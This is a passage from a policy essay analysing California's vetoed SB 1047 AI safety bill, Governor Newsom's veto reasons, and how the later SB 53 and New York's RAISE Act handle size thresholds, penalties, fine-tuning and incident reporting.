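- Large companies might use their influence over the rules to keep smaller competitors out.

Anthropic agreed with the first point, but thought the young science was a reason both to avoid prescribing particular tests and to push companies to develop better ones. The second point offered a good alternative for some biological and nuclear risks, but not for cyberattacks, which need no special materials. The third point was more persuasive about modified copies than about new covered models, which few organisations could afford to train in 2024.

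Russell Wald, deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading AI companies without helping universities and open-source developers. Removing early penalties was a substantive change for a company that might have owed $20 million. But Wald had a point about universities, because the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning made no difference at 2024 prices.

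The Legislature could answer objections to the Frontier Model Division, sworn certifications and uniform prices by removing or replacing those provisions. No amendment could resolve the objections that regulation should be federal or that reliable tests did not exist. The Legislature could have changed the rule that based coverage on a model's size, but it chose not to. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this rule regulated harmless large models and ignored dangerous small ones.

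### The veto

Newsom (2024) based his veto mainly on that objection. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He argued that regulation had to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

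Governor Newsom rejected OpenAI's argument that AI safety regulation should be left to the federal government, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences.

None of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto depended on a duty that the August amendments had changed. He did not mention perjury, reasonable care, penalties imposed before any harm occurred, or fine-tuning. His phrase "stringent standards" could have referred to reasonable care, but he objected that the standards applied to the wrong systems. His veto message contains only the reasons he chose to give, so it cannot be used to determine whether the amendments also affected his decision.

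The June amendments had more to do with Newsom's complaint. In the February text, the benchmark test and the exemption for harmless models both depended on what a model could do as well as on its size, and the Legislature removed both in June. The February text would therefore have met part of his objection. It still would not have covered a small model trained only to design viruses, because such a model would do badly on general benchmarks.

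Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly consisted of having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This fairly summarizes much of the bill, but it leaves out the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, which applied whatever the company's policy was.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the condition that the act be amended to bring it closer to California's law. She signed those amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

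Both laws still use size to decide which models to cover. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in SB 1047. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom's main criticism of SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, which suggests that a size threshold bothered him less when the attached duties were lighter.

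| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Large developers publish and follow their own safety framework | Same, with more detail required in the framework |
| False statements | Banned only if they break another state law | Materially false statements about risk or the framework banned, with a good-faith exception | Same |
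| Penalties without harm | Main penalty only if the risk is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Fine-tuned models | Separate thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 total | Same |

SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal than to either version of SB 1047. Companies largely decide what is in their frameworks, and the state can punish them for ignoring a framework or lying about it. As Anthropic had asked, SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, leaves out the catch-all class of harms and excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The main part of the proposal that SB 53 omits is the rule on sharing liability after a catastrophe.

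### Frameworks without a standard of care

Both laws include a legislative finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The finding states intent, and the duties that follow concern frameworks, reports and truthful statements. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* catastrophic risk, while California's law requires them to describe how they *approach* it. New York's wording makes a vague framework harder to defend, but a company could still describe weak precautions in detail.

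In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had argued that harder incentives were needed because, if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, however, it praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. That criticism is hard to reconcile with its letter to Newsom, where it said the details of a company's protocol under the amended SB 1047 were "up to them".

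### Early penalties return

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement or breaking its own framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. A developer can do all of these without hurting anyone. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it, according to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk. New York's 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act cut its maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

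Consider again the company that spends $200 million on computing power and ignores its own safety plan without hurting anyone. Its maximum main penalty fell from $20 million in SB 1047's July text to nothing in the enrolled text. Under SB 53, it can owe up to $1 million. The later laws restored a penalty for breaches that harm no one, but in this example it is a twentieth of the July amount. For a company large enough to owe it, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

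New York kept the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline that Anthropic had opposed in 2024. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and both laws require a large developer's framework to cover the use of outside evaluators. Both also require large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whereas SB 1047 would have banned such use if the risk was unreasonable.

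### One total for training and fine-tuning

Both laws count the original training together with any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the model is over the threshold. The rule also avoids a gap in SB 1047, which might have left out a company's own chatbot because its fine-tuning cost less than $10 million.

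A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer. The definition is based on the computing power "the person has used", which seems to mean the startup must reach 10^26 operations itself. That is more than three times SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25, though the definition sets no minimum cost. A company that spent more than $10 million adding 5 × 10^25 operations to another company's open model would have become a developer under SB 1047, but on this reading it has no developer's duties under either later law.
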